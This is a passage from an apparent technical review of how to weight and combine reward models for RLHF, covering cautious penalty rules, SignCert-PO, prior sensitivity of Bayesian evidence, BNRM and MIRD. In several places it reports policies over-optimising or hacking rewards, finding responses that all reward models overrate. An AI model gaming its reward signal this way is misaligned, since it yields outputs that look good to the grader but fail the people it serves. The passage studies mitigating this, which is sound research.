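| Lowest score | 2 | 2 |

With equal weights, every cautious rule in the table ranks a response that all three models score at 5 above this one. Only the lowest-score rule still does so when the weights are concentrated, because it ignores them. The models disagree just as much as before, but the two dissenting scores now add little to the weighted variance.

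Evidence weights easily become this uneven. A lead of only 6.9 nats for the first model over each of the others is enough, far less than the 90 nats in the earlier example with 90,000 comparisons.

If one of the three models is true and the weights are right, this is not a defect, because there is a 99.8% chance that the response really deserves 9 points and little reason for caution. It is a problem when every model is wrong. The weights then show with near-certainty which model best predicts the annotators' choices, but the reward of an unusual response can still be uncertain. Developers who want a disagreement penalty could use the evidence only to discard poor models, and weight the rest equally when measuring disagreement.

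### The cost of caution

A cautious rule also rejects good responses when one model is merely noisy. Suppose response A is truly worth 6 points and response B is worth 4. Five reward models score B correctly. Four of them also score A correctly, but the fifth gives it 1 point by mistake:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 3.0 | 4.0 |
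| Lowest score | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The plain average and the mild penalty rank the better response first, while the stronger penalty and the worst-case rule do not. The worst-case rule is sensitive to noise even when all the models are equally good. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance, the lowest score has about 45% of that variance, compared with 20% for the average.

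Bengio and colleagues used a simple game to measure how much reward an agent gives up for caution. On each of up to 25 turns, the agent chose one of ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of explosion was too high. When α was close to zero, the cautious bound blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to one, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the plain Bayesian average. The true theory was among those considered, which suits Bayesian averaging best, so the result does not show how the two guardrails would compare when every theory is wrong.

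Ono and colleagues provide a more recent test with language models. They trained policies on summarisation and on following instructions, and measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. For the disagreement penalty, they used ensembles of three reward models and subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation. They also tested a method of their own, SignCert-PO, which uses a single reward model. The table gives win rates in percent:

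| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model, no penalty | Ensemble with penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
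| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On summaries, the penalised ensemble did worse in all four cases than a single reward model with no penalty. On instructions it did better, but only because training without a penalty left the policy worse than it started, while the penalised policies ended up about where they began.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because Ono and colleagues gave it smaller reward models to keep the total size similar. Four of its six results also come from a single run. But when the researchers repeated the Pythia 1B experiment with three full-sized reward models, the win rate was still only 5.9%. Excessive caution alone can hardly explain this, since a policy that was merely too cautious should have stayed near its starting win rate of 15.7%. More likely, the policy found responses that scored well even after the penalty, perhaps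 because all three reward models overrated them.

SignCert-PO applies caution separately to each response. The training algorithm samples several responses to a prompt and makes each one more likely if it scores above the group's average, and less likely if it scores below. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse that decision:

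Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the response's score minus the group's average, h is the vector of features that the last layer receives, and h̄ is the group's average vector. A response with unusual features and only a modest lead has a small Δ. The method multiplies each response's update by 1 − ε/Δ, so a fragile decision has less influence, and if Δ is below ε the update changes direction.

SignCert-PO achieved the highest win rate of the five training methods compared in five of the six settings. It needs no ensemble, and therefore no weights. It still needs a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

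## How far the choice of prior moves the weights

Evidence weights depend on how widely each model's prior spreads its probability. Two developers with the same networks and the same comparisons can therefore get very different evidence weights if they choose different priors. Stacking weights depend on the priors only through the trained models' predictions, and equal weights don't depend on them at all.

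### One parameter

Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single unknown number whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. The prior is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10. In the version Yao writes out, each observation equals this number plus noise with a variance of 1. If ten observations average 0.5, the posterior mean is 0.4995. Raising the prior's standard deviation to 100 moves the posterior mean only to 0.499995, so the model's predictions hardly change. But the evidence falls to about a tenth of its original value, and with a standard deviation of 1,000 it falls to about a hundredth.

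The evidence falls because a wider prior gives less probability to values near 0.5, the only ones that fit well. The prior's density there is about 0.04 when the standard deviation is 10, 0.004 when it is 100, and 0.0004 when it is 1,000. If a rival model had the same evidence as this model with a standard deviation of 10, each would have a weight of 0.5. Widening this model's prior would reduce its weight to 0.09 at a standard deviation of 100 and 0.01 at 1,000, although its predictions would be as good as before.

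A very wide prior is a strong claim, although it looks like an admission of ignorance. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it gives a 99.9% probability that the parameter lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022) warn in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* that diffuse priors suit parameter estimation but can be very informative in model comparison. They also show that the choice of prior alone can move a model's evidence anywhere between the likelihoods of its worst and best parameter settings.

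Hu and McEwen (2026) explain in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* that the prior's influence on parameter estimates typically fades as data accumulate, but the evidence always remains sensitive to the prior's width. However, a factor of 10 in the evidence is only 2.3 nats, and differences in fit can be much larger. In the earlier example with 90,000 comparisons, a tiny difference in accuracy amounted to 90 nats. With only one parameter, the prior's width matters mainly when the models are nearly tied.

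### The Lindley-Bartlett paradox

If the prior keeps getting wider, the evidence eventually approaches zero whatever the data are. Statisticians call this the Lindley-Bartlett paradox. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives a formula for a simple case. One model fixes an average effect at exactly zero, while the other gives it a normal prior with standard deviation τ. For n observations with a variance of 1, the first model's evidence divided by the second's is

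√(1 + nτ²) · exp(−(z²/2) · nτ²/(1 + nτ²)),

where z is the observed average divided by its standard error. As τ grows, the exponential settles at a constant while the square root grows without limit. A reward model with an adjustable preference for length would therefore lose to one that ignores length, however clearly annotators preferred longer responses, if its prior were wide enough.

Less extreme priors can also reverse the result. With z = 2 and n = 50, the ratio is 0.83 for τ = 0.8 and 1.47 for τ = 1.5, so the weight of the model with an adjustable effect falls from 0.55 to 0.40. With z = 1.96 and n = 5,000, changing τ from 0.05 to 2 reduces that weight from 0.62 to 0.05. Lovric proves that some prior width reverses the result whenever z is above 1 or below −1. But both examples are borderline. For z = 5 and n = 50, τ would have to be about 38,000 to favour the model with no effect,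 a  width nobody would defend.

A prior widened without limit becomes improper. It gives every value on an unbounded range the same density, so its total probability is infinite. Its density is c · h(θ), where the constant c is arbitrary. This constant cancels in the posterior but remains in the evidence. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) shows that the ratio of two models' evidence then contains the ratio of two arbitrary constants, so the weights are undefined.

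The exception is a parameter that all the models share. *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection* (2012) justifies an improper prior in this case by showing that the evidence ratio under ever wider proper priors converges to the ratio under the improper one. In an example from *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (2026), widening a shared prior sends both models' log evidence towards minus infinity, but the difference between them converges to a constant. This exception doesn't apply to reward models built on different base networks, because a parameter in one has no counterpart in the other.

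### From one parameter to a network

For a network, the Laplace formula for the evidence shows how much the prior precision λ matters. Suppose that the curvatures h₁, …, h_m of the log-likelihood stay fixed as λ changes. Differentiating the terms that contain λ gives

d log Z / d log λ = m/2 − (λ/2)‖θ*‖² − ½ Σ_i λ/(h_i + λ),

where Z is the evidence and θ* the peak of the posterior. The peak itself may move as λ changes, but this has no first-order effect on the fit and distance terms, because θ* already maximises their sum. Since 1 − λ/(h_i + λ) = h_i/(h_i + λ), the expression simplifies to

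d log Z / d log λ = ½(γ − λ‖θ*‖²), with γ = Σ_i h_i/(h_i + λ).

The quantity γ is the effective number of parameters. A direction in parameter space adds 0.99 to γ if the data are 99 times as informative about it as the prior, 0.5 if the two are equally informative, and nothing if the data give no information about it. A LoRA reward model with millions of trainable parameters may therefore have a γ much smaller than its parameter count.

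When the prior is very wide, λ‖θ*‖² is close to zero and γ is nearly constant. Multiplying the prior's standard deviation by 10 divides λ by 100, which lowers the log evidence by (γ/2) ln 100 = γ ln 10. With γ = 1, the evidence falls by a factor of 10, as in the one-parameter example. With γ = 50, the log evidence falls by 115 nats, more than the 90 nats that separated the two reward models with 90,000 comparisons.

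Much smaller changes can also matter. In the earlier table of evidence weights, model A's lead of 1.4 nats gave it four times the weight of model B. If A's γ is 50 and its prior is already diffuse, making that prior 3% wider removes the lead.

The choice of prior still affects the weights when every reward model has the same λ. If one model has a γ of 50 and another has 60, making both priors ten times wider lowers the second model's log evidence by 23 nats more than the first's, which changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 10¹⁰.

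### Prior choices hidden in LoRA

Few developers have beliefs about individual network parameters, so they often make choices that affect the prior for other reasons. LoRA's rank, the shared inner dimension of the two matrices in the correction BA, is one example. Developers usually choose it to fit a computing budget. Kuśmierczyk, da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, show what it does to the prior. Each entry of BA is a sum of ρ products, where ρ is the rank. If every entry of A and B has variance 1/λ, each product has variance 1/λ² and the sum has variance ρ/λ². Standard implementations then multiply BA by α/ρ, where α is a fixed setting, so the variance of each entry of the correction becomes

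V = α²/(ρλ²).

At a fixed λ and α, raising the rank from 8 to 64 cuts this variance to an eighth. Some implementations multiply by α/√ρ instead, and then the rank has no effect on the variance. The same λ can therefore correspond to different beliefs about the reward, depending on the software's convention.

Rank also changes the prior's shape. The product of two normal variables has heavier tails than a normal variable, but the tails of the sum get lighter as a higher rank adds more products. A prior on A and B therefore makes large corrections more likely at low rank than at high rank, even if V is the same.

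The evidence estimate can also depend on the initial scale of the parameters, because Laplace-LoRA adds the prior only after ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at random values whose scale depends on the size of the layer's input. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves BA and all the scores unchanged. But if the squared entries of each matrix originally added up to 100, their combined total rises from 200 to 425, and with λ = 1 the distance term in the Laplace formula falls by 112.5 nats. The curvature term also changes. Training under the prior would balance the two matrices, and the exact evidence does not depend on where training ended.

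### Letting the data set the prior

Developers can avoid guessing the prior width by choosing the λ that maximises each model's evidence. Setting the derivative above to zero gives λ = γ/‖θ*‖², so the prior variance equals the sum of the squared parameters divided by the effective number of parameters. Small errors in λ barely change the evidence because its slope is zero at the maximum.

Larger errors in the prior width still move the weights. The table shows their effect with the trained parameters held fixed and γ fixed at 50. The last column gives the model's weight against a rival that would have equal weight if the model's prior had the best width.

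| Prior's standard deviation relative to the best | Change in log evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.05 | −0.1 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | −6.4 | 0.002 |
| 2 | −15.9 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | −90.4 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

This method uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to judge the model, but that matters little when each model has only one λ. A developer could also take the hierarchical approach, one of the remedies that Llorente and colleagues discuss, and average the evidence over λ. Suppose two models with γ = 50 and γ = 60 both have a flat prior on log λ over the same wide range. As a function of log λ, the evidence has a peak whose width is about √(2/γ), or 0.20 for the first model and 0.18 for the second. The width of the prior range cancels in the comparison, so averaging changes the gap between the log evidences by only 0.09 nats from its value at the best λ for each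 model.

Tuning λ can offset a change in α, since only the ratio of α to λ affects V. It cannot correct the prior's shape or the assumption that every layer should have the same λ. The method also needs a reliable estimate of the evidence, and the usual estimate can be poor for LoRA.

### Matching priors through their predictions

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues set the prior before fine-tuning, by asking how much the network's predictions should change. Their method for a yes-or-no task has four steps:

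1. For each training example n, compute the residual e_n, which is the label (0 or 1) minus the pretrained network's probability. Also compute the gradient g_n of that probability with respect to the weights that LoRA will adjust.
2. Use the fact that one correction affects every example. Under the prior, the residuals of two examples n and m have an expected product of about V · g_nᵀg_m, while independent noise in their labels averages out.
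3. Find the V that best fits these products over all pairs, which is V̂ = Σ e_n e_m g_nᵀg_m / Σ (g_nᵀg_m)², with both sums over pairs of different examples.
4. Convert it to a prior precision, λ = α/√(ρV̂).

This took at most 40 seconds in the experiments, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. On artificial tasks with a known prior, the average estimate of the prior's scale was within 6% of the true value, excluding a few cases in which V̂ was not positive.

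They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on three sets of reviews (CR, MR and SST-2) and one of news articles (AG News). They compared choosing λ by matching, by maximising the Laplace evidence, and by minimising the error on a held-out fifth of the examples. The table gives the average negative log-probability of the correct label on test data, in nats, so lower is better. Results in the "network alone" column ignore uncertainty about the parameters.

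| Task | Examples | Network alone | Evidence | Matching | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1,024 | 0.747 | 1.034 | 0.395 | 0.307 |
| AG News | 4,096 | 0.473 | 0.354 | 0.277 | 0.258 |
| CR | 1,024 | 0.574 | 0.475 | 0.218 | 0.190 |
| CR | 3,012 | 0.440 | 0.322 | 0.170 | 0.165 |
| MR | 1,024 | 0.807 | 0.514 | 0.331 | 0.263 |
| MR | 4,096 | 0.635 | 0.284 | 0.296 | 0.253 |
| SST-2 | 1,024 | 0.479 | 0.412 | 0.231 | 0.167 |
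| SST-2 | 4,096 | 0.332 | 0.160 | 0.203 | 0.152 |

Choosing the prior by validation worked best throughout. Choosing it by the evidence worked badly with 1,024 examples, and on AG News it was worse than ignoring uncertainty. With 4,096 examples, it beat matching on MR and SST-2. With 64 AG News examples, using the prior chosen by the evidence reduced accuracy from 86% to 40%.

These failures came largely from training without a prior, which leaves the parameters away from the posterior peak that the Laplace formula assumes. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found that maximising the evidence then gave values of λ orders of magnitude below the matched ones. The formula λ = γ/‖θ*‖² suggests why. Training without a prior can make the parameters large, and overconfident predictions have little curvature, which lowers γ. When the researchers trained the network under the matched prior instead, maximising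 the evidence gave a λ close to the matched value, and the network predicted about as well as it did with the matched value. Developers who want to tune λ by evidence should therefore use a prior during training.

Matching worked less well at high ranks. Keeping V fixed requires λ to fall in proportion to 1/√ρ, but the λ that predicted best fell almost in proportion to 1/ρ. At rank 64 on AG News, the matched λ was typically 835 and gave a test error of 0.486, while the best λ was 158 and gave 0.300. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues trace the mismatch to the standard prediction method, which treats the network as linear around its trained parameters. The Laplace evidence also relies on an approximation around those parameters, so matching priors may not make its values comparable across ranks.

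Matching is also harder to apply to reward models, because it starts from a pretrained network that can already attempt the task, whereas a new reward model usually has an untrained output layer and meaningless scores. The method might suit a language model prompted to judge which response is better, but Kuśmierczyk and colleagues did not test it on preferences or use any of these priors to weight one model against another.

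### Using some of the data to form the prior

Statisticians also deal with vague priors by using a small part of the data to narrow them before comparing models. A partial Bayes factor, like Lotfi and colleagues' conditional marginal likelihood, updates each model's prior on a small training set, then compares the models' evidence on the remaining data.

The result can depend on which data go into the training set. *Default Bayes Factors for Testing the (In)equality of Several Population Variances* (2020) describes two solutions. The intrinsic Bayes factor averages over many training sets, which for reward models would mean fitting each network many times. The fractional Bayes factor avoids splitting the data by using a small power b of the whole likelihood as the training information. Each model's evidence becomes

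∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ / ∫ p(D | θ, M)ᵇ p(θ | M) dθ.

In the one-parameter example, making the prior ten times wider divides both integrals by about 10 and leaves their ratio unchanged. The arbitrary constant of an improper prior cancels in the same way.

The choice of b still matters, as *Objective Bayes Covariate-Adjusted Sparse Graphical Model Selection* (2015) acknowledges. For a network with a diffuse prior, the Laplace approximation turns the logarithm of the ratio into

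(1 − b) log p(D | θ*, M) + (γ/2) log b.

The prior precision no longer appears, but each effective parameter now carries a penalty of ½ log(1/b) nats. If two reward models' γ differ by 10, reducing b from 1/100 to 1/1,000 changes the gap between their log weights by 11.5 nats, and so the ratio of their weights by a factor of 100,000. A tenfold change in the prior's width would have changed the gap by twice as much. Because all the models share one explicit setting, b, hidden differences between their priors matter less.

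Yao describes intrinsic Bayesian model averaging as more robust to vague priors than the ordinary kind, but notes that it reportedly does worse than stacking.

### Reporting weights for a range of priors

A developer could also accept that the weights depend on the prior and show by how much. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the formal version of this approach, in which the analyst specifies a class of plausible priors and finds the range of evidence ratios they produce. For complex models, this can require too much computation to be practical.

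Hu and McEwen reduce the computation by reusing parameter samples from one fit. They resample these in proportion to the new prior's density divided by the old one's, and estimate the new evidence without evaluating the likelihood again. In a problem from cosmology, this was about 3,000 times faster than refitting for one alternative prior and 6,000 times for another. The method fails if the new prior is so narrow that it concentrates on parameter values the old samples rarely include, though in their tests a diagnostic flagged the failures.

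The Laplace formula makes the range even easier to compute, because once a developer knows the curvatures, evaluating the evidence at another λ takes almost no time if the trained parameters stay fixed. Deciding how to use the range is harder. If a reward model with γ = 50 could plausibly have either of two diffuse priors that differ tenfold in width, its weight might range from nearly zero to nearly one. Training a policy requires a single reward, and such a range gives no reason to prefer one weight to another. The developer would at least know not to trust the evidence weights, and equal weights would then be a sensible fallback.

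### Priors that carry useful knowledge

Sensitivity to the prior is an advantage if the prior contains real knowledge. Llorente and colleagues point out that it gives the analyst an extra way to balance underfitting against overfitting. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) offer some support from reinforcement learning. They found that the trained parameters of Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of an action, had heavier tails than the usual Gaussian prior allows. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted the parameters better and improved performance. Priors learned from other tasks worked better still.

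The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) applies this idea to over-optimisation. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, start from the belief that a good reward depends on a few features of a response, and that ordinary reward models pick up many irrelevant ones. They write the reward as

r(x,y) = Σ_j a_j(x,y) · φ_j,

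where a_j measures how strongly feature j is present in the response and φ_j is the feature's weight across all responses. Neither can be negative, and both have Gamma priors intended to keep most values near zero. The rewards then enter the usual Bradley-Terry formula. A language model supplies an approximate posterior for each a_j. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood minus η times the KL divergence of the approximate posteriors from the priors.

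Duan and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 40,000 comparisons and measured their accuracy in percent:

| Test set | Standard reward model | Ensemble | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (the training source) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3 | 72.2 | 83.6 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 65.2 | 72.5 |

The gains over the standard model were smaller with the newer Gemma 2 2B, at 2.7 to 4.0 points. BNRM also relied less on length. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.12 with length, compared with 0.49 for the standard model, on a test set whose worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted. In best-of-n sampling, Duan and colleagues report that the standard model led to over-optimisation as KL increased, while BNRM's scores stayed aligned with the gold reward.

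The results after reinforcement learning are less clear. Human experts compared the trained Llama 3.1 8B policy with the original on 50 pairs of responses, and preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31%. Because the comparison was with the untrained policy, it does not show that BNRM is better than an ordinary reward model. On eight benchmarks, the reported average gains were 12.2 points for this policy and 6.6 for another based on Llama 3. The individual scores imply gains of only 7.5 and 0.2, and about two-thirds of the larger gain comes from one trivia benchmark.

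It is also unclear how much the prior contributed. Duan and colleagues set η to 0.00001, whereas a standard variational approximation to the Bayesian posterior would use 1. They found that BNRM beat the standard model even at extreme values of η. The improvement may therefore come more from the non-negative features and the noise in training than from the Gamma priors.

BNRM uses its prior to shape a single reward model, without computing evidence or using it to weight an ensemble. Evidence depends only on how well a model predicts the annotators' choices, so a prior that made a model safer to optimise could even lower that model's weight.

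## Whether evidence tracks accuracy when every model is wrong

Even if developers agreed on the priors, evidence weights would help only if reward models with higher evidence were also more accurate. With enough data, this holds when one of the models is true. When they are all wrong, one model usually still gets nearly all the weight, but it may not be the most accurate, or it may be only slightly more accurate than the others.

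### Why one model gets nearly all the weight

Suppose reward models A and B have fixed parameters and are compared on N annotated comparisons. For comparison i, let z_i be the log-probability A gives to the annotator's choice minus the log-probability B gives it. The log of the ratio of A's evidence weight to B's is then z₁ + … + z_N. If the comparisons are independent and each z_i has mean δ and standard deviation s, the sum has mean Nδ and standard deviation s√N.

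The mean δ equals B's KL divergence from the true process minus A's. Each divergence is the true process's expected log-probability minus the model's, so the true process's term cancels. Because Nδ grows faster than s√N, the model closest to the truth in KL divergence eventually gets all the weight. If the models have parameters to learn, their complexity penalties typically grow only with log N, too slowly to change the outcome.

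Suppose A is better by 0.002 nats per comparison and there are 50,000 comparisons. A's expected lead is 100 nats, which leaves B with a weight of about e^−100, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Yet A typically gives the annotators' choices a probability only 0.2% higher than B does.

Such extreme weights would be reasonable if A were true and B were close to it. Then δ would be about s²/2, so s would be about 0.06, and A's lead would average 100 nats with a standard deviation of 14. B would almost never lead. But two wrong models can differ much more on individual comparisons while being almost equally good on average. If their score differences typically disagree by 0.6 points on pairs where either response is about equally likely to be preferred, s is about 0.3, and the standard deviation of A's lead is 67 nats. B then leads in about 7% of datasets, usually with nearly all the weight. Fewer than 2% of datasets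 give both models a weight above 0.01. Developers would need about 122,000 comparisons for B to lead in only 1% of datasets.

### Equally wrong models

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this problem because Bayesian methods often give probabilities close to 1 to evolutionary trees that contradict one another. In their simplest example, two models of a fair coin put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The models are equally wrong, and an equal mixture of them would be exactly right. But one model gets a weight above 0.99 in 73% of datasets after 1,000 tosses and in 99% after a million, and it is equally likely to be either model.

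The coin could also represent annotators who are indifferent to length, with one reward model that favours short responses and another that favours long ones. Suppose the longer response wins 510 of 1,000 comparisons, well within chance variation. The model that favours long responses gets an evidence weight of 0.9997. Stacking gives it a weight of 0.55, so the mixture predicts that the longer response wins with probability 0.51.

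Yang and Zhu also replaced the 0.4 model with one that gives heads a probability of 0.42, which is slightly better than its rival at 0.6. The better model eventually gets nearly all the weight, but with 1,000 tosses the worse one gets a weight above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. That figure stays above 1% until there are more than 11,611 tosses. The problem does not arise when both models are wrong in the same direction, such as 0.4 and 0.42. Averaging reward models helps most when they have opposite biases, which is also when evidence weights can be least reliable.

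Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar instability in published research. An influential economics paper had compared a model of the economy with eight variants, one of which got a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 datasets resampled from the original data. In 35% of them, some model had a probability above 0.99, but it was one of five different models depending on the dataset. In a neuroscience study, the original analysis gave a probability of 1.00 to the hypothesis that speech signals enter a network through one particular brain region, but some of the resampled datasets gave conclusive support to another region.

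Oelrich and colleagues also derived what makes the weights unstable for two linear regressions that assume the same noise variance σ². Across datasets, the variance of the log evidence ratio is

(σ*²/σ²) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² · ‖H₁ − H₂‖².

Here σ*² is the true noise variance, μ₁ and μ₂ are the models' approximations to the true averages, and H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the data into each model's predictions. The variance is large when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have a lot of flexibility that they do not share, and when they underestimate the noise.

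Reward models are not linear regressions, but they could easily meet all three conditions. In the T5 experiments, the best ensembles had members with different pretraining seeds, and these members disagreed more often about which response was best. If the linear regression result carries over to reward models, the diversity that makes an ensemble useful also makes its evidence weights less stable.

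### A small test with generated models

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, by Anant Bhide and colleagues, compares evidence weights with stacking when there is no reason to expect any candidate model to be true. In Large Language Bayes, a language model reads a description of a problem and writes many candidate statistical models as short programs. Bhide and colleagues generated 250 programs for each of three tasks, which were to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. They removed duplicates and programs that did not work, then fitted the rest. Each task used 20 counties for training and 10 for testing. The scores in the table are log predictive densities on the test counties, so higher is better.

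| Task | Largest evidence weight | Stacking weights | Score with evidence weights | Score with stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The near-tie counts against reading evidence weights as a measure of relative accuracy. For hurricanes, stacking gave practically no weight to the program that had all the evidence weight, yet the score barely changed. For floods, splitting the weight between two programs left the score the same to three decimals, so they almost certainly made nearly identical predictions for the test counties. One still had virtually all the evidence weight, perhaps because their priors differed. But concentrating the weight on one program did not make the predictions noticeably worse, so someone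 who only wanted to predict losses had no reason to prefer stacking.

Each task had ten test counties and some losses were very large, so one unusual county can dominate the score, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It was also a weak test of stacking, because Bhide and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the stacking weights towards the evidence weights. The stacked ensembles had an effective size (1/Σw_k²) of between 1.6 and 1.9 equally weighted programs.

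### Evidence judges the prior

Lotfi and colleagues argue that evidence can mislead for a more basic reason. Evidence measures how probable the training data were under a model's prior, whereas a trained model's accuracy depends on its posterior. A model with a vague prior can learn quickly and predict well, but still have low evidence because its early predictions were poor.

They illustrate this with 100 data points generated from sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies, plus noise. One model included all nine frequencies and another only the lowest three. The prior gave every coefficient a variance of 1, although the true coefficients of the higher frequencies were much smaller. The three-frequency model fitted the true curve poorly, but its log evidence was 53.8, compared with 28.9 for the nine-frequency model. The larger model predicted new points better after about 50 data points,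 but its evidence did not overtake the smaller model's until 297. With a prior that matched the true coefficients, the larger model predicted well from the start. Evidence can therefore favour the less accurate model even when one candidate, here the larger model, contains the true process.

The evidence also ignores a benefit of averaging. Lotfi and colleagues write it as

log p(D | M) = E[log p(D | θ, M)] − KL(posterior ‖ prior),

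where the expectation is over the posterior. The first term is the average fit of individual parameter settings, not the fit of their averaged predictions. If different settings make different errors that cancel out, the averaged predictions improve but the evidence gets no credit for it.

Lotfi and colleagues compared evidence with accuracy for 25 neural networks, following the setup of Immer and colleagues' image-classification experiments. When they fixed the prior precision λ at 100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. The correlation was negative at 0.1 and more negative at 0.001, although λ had little effect on accuracy. Tuning λ by the evidence, as Immer and colleagues did, made the overall correlation positive again. But when each network had only one λ, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks. A positive correlation across very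 different architectures can therefore hide a negative one among similar networks, which is a concern for ensembles of similar reward models.

The Laplace approximation may cause part of this failure. Because it measures only one peak of the posterior, widening a prior to include other equally good peaks lowers the estimate even if the true evidence stays the same. But developers must use approximations for large networks, so the failure matters to them whatever its cause.

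Lotfi and colleagues' partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the predictions made before data point m:

log p(D_m, …, D_n | D₁, …, D_(m−1), M).

In the wave example, conditioning on 85 points and averaging over 200 random orders changed the scores to 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 11.45 for the three-frequency model. Among the image classifiers, the conditional score was positively correlated with accuracy at both high and low values of λ. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident, and rescaling their confidence improved the correlation.

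Conditional scores still produce extreme weights. In the earlier example, scoring only the last 10,000 of the 50,000 comparisons would leave a gap of 20 nats and give the runner-up a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁹.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the evidence by citing PAC-Bayes theorems, which guarantee that a model with high evidence performs well on new data from the same source. Lotfi and colleagues accept the connection but deny that it justifies choosing models by their evidence. A model with low evidence has a weaker guarantee but may still predict better than one with high evidence. The *Primer* describes the debate as "far from concluded".

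Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that the remedy, the conditional score, can also favour the model that generalises worse when data are scarce. This can happen if the model with the prior better suited to the data is also further from the truth, so that it predicts well early on but has less room to improve. The choice of m therefore matters, and setting m close to n turns the conditional score into an ordinary held-out test.

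### Confident sources that contradict each other

When two reward models confidently disagree, developers may not want to commit to either. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider an agent that learns about its reward from two conflicting sources, at least one of which is wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake.

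The standard Bayesian approach treats both sources as evidence about one true reward and multiplies their likelihoods. Suppose one source estimates the value of cake at 0 and the other at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This posterior is narrower than either estimate, but it is centred on a value that is very unlikely under both. Bayesian model averaging would not produce this compromise, but it could easily give almost all the weight to one source.

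Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a broader distribution over rewards, for an agent that can learn more before it does anything irreversible. They propose four requirements:

1. The distribution should include every reward that takes the value of each feature from one source or the other, in case the errors affect features independently.
2. It should include intermediate trade-offs. If one source mainly values cheap flights and the other short ones, the agent should consider flights in between.
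3. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
4. The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally common.

A distribution that includes many possible rewards tends to be less informative. If it allows for many kinds of error, it will also include rewards that lead to behaviour neither source recommends.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behaviours instead of rewards. It simulates a set of action sequences, a random share from an agent that optimises the first reward and the rest from an agent that optimises the second. It then infers a single reward that would explain the whole set. Repeating this many times produces a distribution over rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that optimising any reward in this distribution achieves at least as much true reward as optimising the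 worse of the two original rewards. MIRD meets the third and fourth requirements. A variant, MIRD-IF, adds agents whose rewards mix features from both sources. It meets the first, second and fourth requirements, but only a weak version of the third.

One test of these methods used a small simulated kitchen. An agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it could not undo any of these steps. One reward source gave cake 3 points, the other gave toast 3, and both gave pasta 1. When the agent added the two rewards, it made cake or toast immediately. With MIRD it made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF it left the flour alone in case pasta was the right choice.

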